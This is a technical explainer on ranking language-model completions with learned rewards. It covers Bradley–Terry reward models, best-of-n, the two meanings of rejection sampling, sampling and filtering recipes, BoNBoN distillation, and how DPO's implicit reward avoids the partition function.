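# Ranking completions with learned rewards: best-of-n, rejection sampling, and whether implicit rewards suffice

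## Reward models, best-of-n and the two meanings of rejection sampling

Ranking completions with a learned reward is a way to get better text from a language model. The model generates several answers to the same request, a scorer gives each one a number, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. The reward is called "learned" because developers fit the scorer to a record of which answers people preferred instead of writing its rules by hand. A deployed system can run this method on every question and show the user only the highest-scoring answer. A training team can also run it on a large collection of questions and then train the model further on the answers it keeps.

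The scorer is usually a separate network, but a language model trained on human preferences can also score an answer through the probabilities it gives to it. In theory, this score equals the underlying reward minus a constant that differs from request to request and is impractical to compute. The missing constant may matter, and the scores may rank the answers in the wrong order, but either problem can occur without the other.

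### Prompts, completions and policies

A language model takes a *prompt*, written $x$, and produces a full response called a *completion*, written $y$. It builds the completion one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one and appends it. The probability of the whole completion, $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A language model seen as a distribution over completions is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Because the draws are random, the same prompt yields different completions on different runs, and some are better than others, which makes it possible to select among them.

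Preference training begins from an existing policy, usually one already trained on examples of good answers. This starting point is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of how far a trained policy has moved from it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over completions drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. For example, if there are only two possible completions, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)$, about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same.

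Developers care about this distance because a learned reward is reliable only near the text it was trained on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and subtracted a multiple of the log-ratio from the reward during training. This penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and kept its summaries from becoming too different from those used to train the reward model.

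### Training a reward model from pairs

An *explicit reward model* takes a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Engineers commonly build one by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that has a single output. The training data are comparisons between completions. For Meta's *Llama 2* models (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from two variants of the model and picked the better one. Meta chose this format over others mainly because it allowed the widest range of prompts, and collected about 1.4 million such pairs.

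A pair contains no number, only a winner, so the designer needs some assumption that connects scores with choices. Almost everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and lets item $i$ beat item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and the probability of preferring completion $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

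$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two completions score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the first about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the prediction is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. The gap is the log-odds of the preference, much as a gap in Elo ratings translates into a chess player's chance of winning. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an OpenAI system that answered questions using a text-based web browser, describes its reward as an Elo score.

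Training then adjusts the network so that the observed choices become likely. For a pair in which the labeller chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the completion with score 2 over the one with score 1. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For *Llama 2*, Meta's team modified the loss slightly so that the chosen completion had to outscore the other by a larger margin when annotators had marked it as significantly better. This made the helpfulness scorer more accurate, mostly on pairs whose responses were clearly different.

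The Bradley–Terry model is a strong simplification. It gives each completion of a prompt a single score, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a true score. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and warns elsewhere that measured preferences may not be transitive.

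*Pairwise accuracy* tests whether a scorer has learned anything. It is the share of held-out labelled pairs, each made of two completions of the same prompt, that the scorer puts in the labelled order. Random guessing gets 50%, and real reward models can score only modestly higher. Meta's helpfulness scorer for *Llama 2* reached 63.2% on the company's own helpfulness test set, but its accuracy depended heavily on how strong the annotators' preference was. It correctly ordered 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where there was little preference to predict.

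The natural comparison for a reward model's accuracy is how often human labellers agree with one another, which is also not high. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. An accuracy in the sixties is therefore not enough to tell whether a scorer is mediocre or close to the best that its labels allow.

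### Best-of-n and win rate

*Best-of-n* is the simplest use of a scorer. It draws $n$ completions of one prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With $n=1$ this is ordinary sampling. Only the scorer needs training, so the language model's weights don't change, but the compute needed for each answer grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights fixed but changes the distribution of its outputs, so we can still measure the KL divergence from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues give this divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for $n=4$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. They also compared best-of-n with policies trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model. At equal average reward, labellers judged the two about equally good, but the trained policies had diverged further from the starting model.

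The *win rate* of one policy against another is the probability that a judge prefers a completion from the first to one from the second, so 50% means they are level. Unlike pairwise accuracy, which evaluates a scorer, win rate evaluates the text that a policy or selection procedure produces. In the summarisation work, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the output of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, 43% of the time.

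A win rate is only as reliable as its judge. Human raters are expensive, so many researchers use another model as the judge. If that judge is also the scorer that picked the completions, a high win rate is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of quality.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Papers on language models often call the keep-the-best procedure *rejection sampling*. Nakano and colleagues use the term interchangeably with *best-of-n*. This is unfortunate, because statisticians used the term first and mean something else by it.

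In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and accepts each draw with a probability calculated so that the accepted draws follow the target. Suppose a source produces A and B equally often, and the target has three As for every B. The sampler accepts every A and accepts each B with probability one third. Out of 600 draws, it accepts about 300 As and 100 Bs, which matches the target, and taking more draws doesn't change the expected proportion.

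If a scorer rates A above B, best-of-10 on the same source returns B only when all ten draws are B, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With a larger $n$, B almost never appears. Statistical rejection sampling is designed to produce a specified mixture of outputs, while best-of-n keeps only the highest-ranked draw.

In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note that "rejection sampling" in work on learning from human feedback usually means best-of-N or top-k-of-N selection. They use the term for the statistical procedure, which accepts each completion with a probability that depends on the size of its reward. Keeping only the top-scored completions, they argue, relies too heavily on the reward model, because nothing keeps the selection close to the original policy. In their scheme, this practice is the extreme case of trusting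 the reward model completely.

Language-model researchers also use "rejection sampling" both with and without training on the selected outputs. WebGPT returned the selected outputs to the reader. Meta's team sampled several outputs for each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on the result, which changed its weights. Lambert calls selection without training "best-of-N" and selection with training "rejection sampling". Clearer, if clumsier, names are *best-of-n* for selection without training, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* for selection with training, and *statistical rejection sampling* for the procedure with acceptance probabilities.

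### Early history and present standing

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n partly to measure how good a metric remains when one optimises hard against it. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one rated highest by the metric, which was either one of their reward models or ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower level of human preference. They listed among the advantages of best-of-n that it is "invariant to monotonic transformations", meaning that changing the scores doesn't change which summary is chosen as long as their order stays the same.

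A year later, best-of-n was the main method of a finished system. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the plain model 68% of the time, and to answers written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did less well, with a 58% win rate over the plain model. The team acknowledged that the comparison was not quite even, because best-of-64 used far more computation on each answer. It also gave the system many attempts at browsing, and the reward model could score them after they were finished.

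*Llama 2* (2023) moved the method into training. Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning up to the fourth version of its preference-trained chat model, then added reinforcement learning on top. It used rejection sampling again for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), typically sampling between 10 and 30 outputs per prompt and using a reward model to choose among them.

In his textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning". He adds that it has no canonical implementation and no settled explanation of why it works so well, and that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use relatives of best-of-N. The prominent examples he names are several years old, so the claim that the method is widely used today rests largely on his experience training such models. The claim is still plausible,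 because a team that already has a reward model needs little else to try the method.

In all of these cases, when the system keeps one winner per prompt, it uses the scores only to rank the completions. The training loss doesn't fully determine those scores, so Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point after training, and they shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models, argues more generally that adding the same amount to the score of every completion of a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy or the ranking within that prompt. For example, scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73% chance that the first completion is preferred as scores of 2 and 1 do.

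## Sampling, scoring and keeping completions

To select completions by score, a team chooses prompts, samples $n$ completions for each, discards the unusable ones, scores the rest and ranks them within each prompt. It then returns the top-ranked completion to the user or fine-tunes a model on the top-ranked completions. Published recipes share this outline but differ in their settings.

### Choosing prompts and drawing completions

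Users supply the prompts in a deployed system, but a training team has to choose its own. Lambert says the simplest option is to reuse every prompt from the earlier round of fine-tuning on example answers, though this can cause some overfitting. Meta's Llama 3 team used the prompts it had gathered while collecting human preferences.

A prompt is only worth including if its completions differ in quality. For *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), a report on a model for WeChat's online shops, the team drew eight completions of each candidate prompt and kept the prompt if the rewards varied and their mean was at most 0.95. They were choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning applies to best-of-n. When all eight completions get the same score, picking the "best" is no better than picking at random, and when nearly all score close to the maximum, there is little left to gain.

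The next setting is the *temperature* $T$, which controls how random the draws are. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, the $n$ completions are almost identical, so ranking them gains little. Many recipes also set *top-p*, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. This cuts off the strangest continuations.

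Stiennon and colleagues sampled their summaries at a temperature of 0.7. The *Llama 2* team compared temperatures by the highest reward among up to 100 samples. For the preference-trained chat model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature shifted during training, so they advise readjusting it. But they measured success with the reward model's own score, and people may not like the high-scoring completions as much as the reward model does.

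Meta's later experience with other languages points to lower temperatures. In early rounds of Llama 3's training, the team picked temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 for prompts in those languages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, high temperatures made the responses more creative but also more likely to switch languages unnaturally, and the team used 0.6 in the final round. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a pool that mixes temperatures, with some completions drawn at 0.2 to be conservative and others at 0.8 to be varied.

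Increasing the number of completions, $n$, has diminishing returns even with a perfect scorer. The best of $n$ draws beats one further draw from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$, because the further draw has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this win rate, which is 80% for $n=4$, 89% for $n=8$, 94% for $n=16$ and 97% for $n=32$. Real scorers make mistakes, so a large $n$ can make the selected completion worse as well as using more compute.

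### Which model generates the completions

The completions usually come from the newest version of the model in training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a paper on the abilities that models lose during preference training, each iteration took 2,048 prompts, drew 32 completions for each from the current model and kept the one with the highest reward. The researchers fine-tuned on the kept completions at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the largest of three values they tried. They found that drawing from the current model was far more sample-efficient than always drawing from the starting checkpoint, which makes sense because a better model produces better candidates to score.

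Training only on the newest samples can also make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained the third preference-tuned version of its *Llama 2* chat model only on samples from the second, and the new version was worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds, the team added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures.

The model that generates the completions can be different from the one that learns from them. For Llama 2, Meta sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected completions. For Llama 3, the team sometimes sampled from the checkpoint that was best at a particular skill, such as a version specialised in code. In later rounds, it also added instructions about tone, style or format while sampling, which led to more comments and clearer variable names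 in code. The team skipped selection for tool use because it saw no gains on its benchmarks.

Drawing many completions of one prompt takes less computation than answering the same number of different prompts, because the model can reuse its intermediate results for the prompt. Meta shared these results across completions with PagedAttention, a memory-management method. It also set a maximum output length and started a request only if enough memory was free for an output of that length. Together, these changes more than doubled the throughput of Llama 3's sampling.

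### Removing duplicates and broken outputs

A length limit truncates some completions before the answer is finished. A reward model trained on finished answers can't reliably score unfinished ones, so it is safer to drop them. But long answers hit the limit more often, so dropping truncated completions biases the pool towards short answers. If many completions are truncated, it is better to raise the limit.

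Exact duplicates get the same score, so removing them saves scoring passes but can't change which text is selected. Duplicates matter more when a team keeps several top-scoring completions per prompt, because the same text could then be kept more than once.

Other checks depend on the task. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training language models, removed missing, empty and otherwise degenerate responses from its preference data before scoring the rest with a reward model. Meta checked that each multilingual response matched the language and script of its prompt before the reward model ranked it. For example, a Hindi question in Latin letters should not get an answer in Devanagari.

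Strict filters can also change which prompts remain. After selecting code responses for Llama 3, Meta had earlier versions of the model score each one, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter disproportionately removed hard prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. A team that filters this way should count the surviving completions for each prompt, because the total can stay high even when a whole class of hard prompts is lost.

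### Scoring, ranking and keeping the winners

To score many completions at once, the software pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest in the batch. Lambert recommends sorting the completions by length first, so that less computation goes into padding.

Some tasks allow an objective check, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a common approach in reinforcement learning, in which the team preferred such checks where they existed and used a learned reward model for prompts without a clear right answer. Filtering with a check can keep several completions for a question, or none, while ranking with a learned reward always selects one, even if every candidate is bad. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, the team drew four completions per question and filtered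 them with an answer check and two further tests, which left about a million examples.

Pass-or-fail checks also produce many ties. Ties are rarer with a learned reward because its scores are continuous, but they can occur when the software rounds the scores. If all the completions were drawn from the same model at the same settings, taking the first of the tied completions is as fair as taking a random one. But if the list has been sorted by length, or low-temperature draws always come first, the code should break ties at random or by a stated preference, such as choosing the shorter text.

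At inference, a system uses only the best completion, but a training team can keep several. *Helios* (2025), a report on a language model for the energy sector, describes training a reward model on pairs, ranking the candidate answers to each question, and fine-tuning on the top $k$ for five epochs with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. A larger $k$ gives more, and more varied, training examples from the same number of generations, but lowers their average score. Teams can also keep the top completions over all prompts, which requires scores that are comparable across prompts.

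Comparing scored selection with random selection tests whether the scorer contributes anything. Lambert supplies code that fine-tunes one model on the highest-scored solutions to grade-school math problems and another on randomly chosen solutions. If the first model is no better than the second, the reward model or the completions are not providing a useful signal. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar baseline at inference. It samples eight responses per prompt, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, and uses two reward models to measure how far the selected response exceeds the average of its pool. This separates the benefit of choosing well from the quality of the generator.

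### Returning the winner or training on it

Best-of-n samples $n$ completions for every request, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples them once for each training prompt.

Suppose $n$ is 16 and a team has 1,000 training prompts. Training on the top-scoring completion for each prompt needs 16,000 generations up front and then one per request, while best-of-n needs 16 per request. After 1,067 requests, best-of-n has used more generations. This count leaves out the compute for scoring and fine-tuning, but a busy service would pass any reasonable break-even point quickly.

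Best-of-n also adds delay, because the system can't show any of an answer until it has scored all the candidates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this delay as a reason the method is infeasible for live voice conversations.

In return, best-of-n keeps its full effect on every request, and a team can replace the scorer at any time without retraining the generator. A model trained on the winners reproduces that effect only approximately, and sometimes hardly at all. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned an image-generating model on the 57.1% of its 357,300 samples that scored at least 0.5. On several benchmarks, the result was no better than the baseline. Training that gave higher-scored samples more weight did better on every measure the paper reports. The experiment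 used images and a fixed threshold instead of one winner per prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about text, but it shows that filtering by reward doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Distilling best-of-n into a policy

*Distilling* best-of-n means training a model so that one draw from it resembles the best of $n$ draws. BoNBoN, proposed by Gui and colleagues in 2024, is a good example because its target follows from the mathematics of best-of-n.

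Let $Q(y)$ be the share of the reference model's completions that score lower than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower, so the best-of-n policy gives it the probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x)\approx n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

With $n=8$, a completion that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 7.5 times as likely as before, and a median completion becomes 1/16 as likely.

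The method makes its training data by drawing $n$ completions for each prompt from the reference model, ranking them with a reward model, and keeping the best and the worst. The simplest way to use these data is to fine-tune on the best completion alone, with the loss $-\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}|x)$. With unlimited data, this fine-tuning would reproduce the best-of-n policy, but in the experiments it improved only marginally on the reference model.

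BoNBoN therefore adds a second loss that also uses the worst completion:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}}|x)}{\pi(y_{\text{worst}}|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}}|x)}-g_n\right)^{2},\qquad g_n=(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k.$$

The first two terms measure how much more the trained policy favours the best completion over the worst than the reference model does. The loss pushes this quantity towards $g_n$, its average value under the exact best-of-n policy. From the formula for $\pi^{(n)}$, the log ratio of that policy to the reference model is $\log n+(n-1)\log Q(y)$. The average of $\log Q$ is $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws and $-(1+1/2+\dots+1/n)$ for the worst. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by $n-1$ gives $g_n$, which is 18.15 for $n=8$.

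This second loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst completions, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls faster. The researchers found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the best completion prevents this by keeping its probability high. The full objective weights the fine-tuning loss by 0.005 and the second loss by 0.995, which makes their contributions roughly equal.

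Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. They compared it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with IPO, a related method from which BoNBoN takes its squared loss. With $n=8$, the BoNBoN dialogue model beat the reference model about 85% of the time, close to the theoretical 89% for best-of-8, and its responses stayed about the same length. DPO and IPO could reach comparable win rates, but their average response was then up to nearly twice as long.

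The same reward model ranked the training data and judged these tests, so the 85% shows that the imitation worked but doesn't measure how often people would prefer the new model.

Several later methods pursue the same goal. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites two of them, BOND, which appeared at a conference in 2025, and Faster WIND, which aims to speed up distillation over repeated rounds. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, a paper on voice conversations, also uses best-and-worst pairs. It scores a model's turns in real dialogues and samples new alternatives to the lowest-scoring turns from the same model. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scored candidates with DPO and compares the result with six other ways of learning from the candidates and with reinforcement learning.

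One of those alternatives adds a term that keeps the winner's probability high, as BoNBoN does. Meta also did this when it trained Llama 3 with DPO, adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred response with a weight of 0.2. BoNBoN's exact objective may not have become standard, but other teams have addressed the same weakness in similar ways.

### What selection costs

For 1,000 prompts and $n=16$, every method needs 16,000 generations. Scoring them with an explicit reward model takes 16,000 passes, one for each completion. An implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for the completion to the reference model's, so scoring takes up to 32,000 passes, 16,000 through each model.

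| Scorer | Generations | Scoring passes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Implicit reward, completions from a third model | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Implicit reward, completions from the trained policy or the reference model, log-probabilities saved | 16,000 | 16,000 |

A scoring pass usually takes much less time than generating a completion, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of a finished completion together. A scorer that needs fewer passes doesn't necessarily use less compute, because an explicit reward model can be much smaller or larger than the two language models used to compute an implicit reward.

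The saving in the last row comes from reusing the token probabilities that the generator computed while sampling. Their logarithms sum to $\log\pi(y|x)$. If the trained policy wrote the completions, the system can save this sum and run only the reference model afterwards. If the reference model wrote them, only the trained policy still has to run. Completions from a third model, such as a newer checkpoint or a larger model, need a pass through both.

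The saved numbers must be the model's own probabilities, before the sampler adjusts them for temperature or top-p. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −0.22, but sampling at a temperature of 2 changes it to −0.41. These errors add up over hundreds of tokens and can change the ranking. The saved numbers are also valid only for the exact prompt used in sampling, including any style instructions. To score the answers without instructions that were added only for sampling, the team has to compute the probabilities again.

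Even with the right settings, generation and training software can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, because they round and order their calculations differently. When the top two completions have nearly equal scores, recomputing their log-probabilities under both models in the same software removes this source of error and adds only four forward passes.

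## Computing an implicit reward without the partition function

An implicit reward scores a completion by the ratio of its probability under a preference-trained policy to its probability under the reference model. This ratio can serve as a reward because of the objective that preference training usually optimises. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived this connection in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and based the DPO method on it.

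### From the training objective to a reward

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's completions. The second is a penalty, scaled by the positive coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. Lambert derives the solution line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on preference training.

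The KL divergence is also an average over completions drawn from $\pi$, so both terms fit into a single average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, and these products generally don't sum to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum fixes this. The sum is the partition function, and the division gives a new distribution $\pi^*$:

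$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

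Earlier researchers had already derived this formula. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms of both sides and rearranged it:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The left-hand side is the implicit reward, $\hat r^*(x,y)$. It equals the reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every completion of $x$.

### The loss of direct preference optimisation

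The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two completions of one prompt. Each reward is the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes the offset:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_1)-\hat r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place. It then applies the same logistic loss that engineers use for an explicit reward model. For a chosen completion $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$,

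$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ is normally a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The gradient then pushes the chosen completion's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. Its weight is close to 1 when the rejected completion's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen one's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

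The offset also cancels when labellers rank more than two completions. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining completion. Every option in a given choice has the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$.

The partition function cancels exactly, but the reward formula holds exactly only for $\pi^*$. A network trained on a limited set of pairs only approximates $\pi^*$, so its log-ratios can misrank completions for reasons unrelated to the partition function.

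### A worked example with four completions

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible completions and that $\beta=1$. The partition function is then the sum of four products.

| Completion | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1.631 | 0.333 | −0.590 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.452 | 0.410 |
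| C | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.205 | 1.410 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.010 | −1.590 |

The products sum to $Z=4.902$, so $\log Z=1.590$, and every implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.590. Subtracting the same constant from each reward preserves the order C, B, A, D and the gaps, so the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers B to A is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, under either reward.

Implicit rewards don't preserve the level of the true rewards. Completion A has a true reward of 1 but an implicit reward of −0.590. The negative value means that the optimal policy gives A a lower probability than the reference model does, not that A is bad. Losing the level doesn't affect the choice among A, B, C and D, but it matters when comparing completions of different prompts.

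Ranking by $\pi^*(y|x)$ alone would return B, whereas ranking by the log-ratio returns C. The optimal policy makes C about four times as likely as before, but B started out six times as likely as C and is still the most probable completion. The order of the probabilities also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.492 and B 0.399, so ranking by probability would return C. The implicit rewards are in the same order at both settings.

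The optimal policy in this example doesn't always produce C, because that would give a reward of 3 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.05)$, about 2.996, for a net value of about 0.004. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.852 and a penalty of 0.262, so its net value is 1.590, which is again $\log Z$. In general, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value the objective can reach for prompt $x$.

### Which part is intractable

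The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible completion. For a real language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ sequences of exactly 100 tokens, and computing the sum requires a reward for each one.

Sampling avoids the full sum, because $Z(x)$ is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions drawn from the reference model. But a few rare completions can dominate this average. With $\beta=0.1$, the default Rafailov and colleagues used, C contributes 99.97% of $Z$ in the example. A sample of 20 draws misses C 36% of the time. When it does, the estimate of $\beta\log Z$ is typically about 1.9 instead of 2.7, and this error of 0.8 is nearly as large as the reward gap between B and C.

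The log-ratio avoids this problem because a language model normalises its probabilities one token at a time. At each position it divides by a sum over the vocabulary, which is feasible to compute, and the product of these token probabilities is already a proper probability for the whole completion. Scoring a finished completion takes one forward pass through each model.

Another obstacle is that the partition function depends on the reward $r$, which DPO never produces separately. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't recover the offset from a DPO-trained policy and its reference model alone, because many reward functions with different offsets lead to exactly the same optimal policy.

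### Equivalence classes of rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$ for some function $f$. This equivalence relation divides reward functions into classes, and they prove two lemmas about what the functions in a class have in common.

The first lemma is that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models, so no number of labelled comparisons can identify the true reward within its class. The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and these factors cancel. If every reward in the example were 100 higher, $Z$ would be $e^{100}$ times as large, but the last two columns of the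 table would not change.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" proves that every class of rewards differing only by a function of the prompt contains a reward of the form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every completion a probability above zero. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this form, where $Z(x)$ is that reward's partition function.

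Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. Suppose two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, gave log-ratio rewards that differed by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y|x)$ would equal $\pi(y|x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every completion. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0.

The partition function of this member is always 1. Putting the example's implicit rewards into the formula for $Z$ gives the terms 0.333, 0.452, 0.205 and 0.010, which are the optimal policy's probabilities, so they sum to 1. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) also describes the partition function as an offset, and notes that a reward equals its log-ratio only when this function is 1.

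DPO therefore loses no generality by using a policy as its reward model, because a policy can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. But the theorem only guarantees that a matching policy exists, and training may not find it.

### What the training pairs leave open

The DPO loss, like the second loss in BoNBoN, doesn't determine how likely the two completions of a pair are overall, which can affect the ranking. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both completions' probabilities by the same number doesn't change the loss. If both probabilities fall, the training data may contain no information about the completions that become more likely instead.

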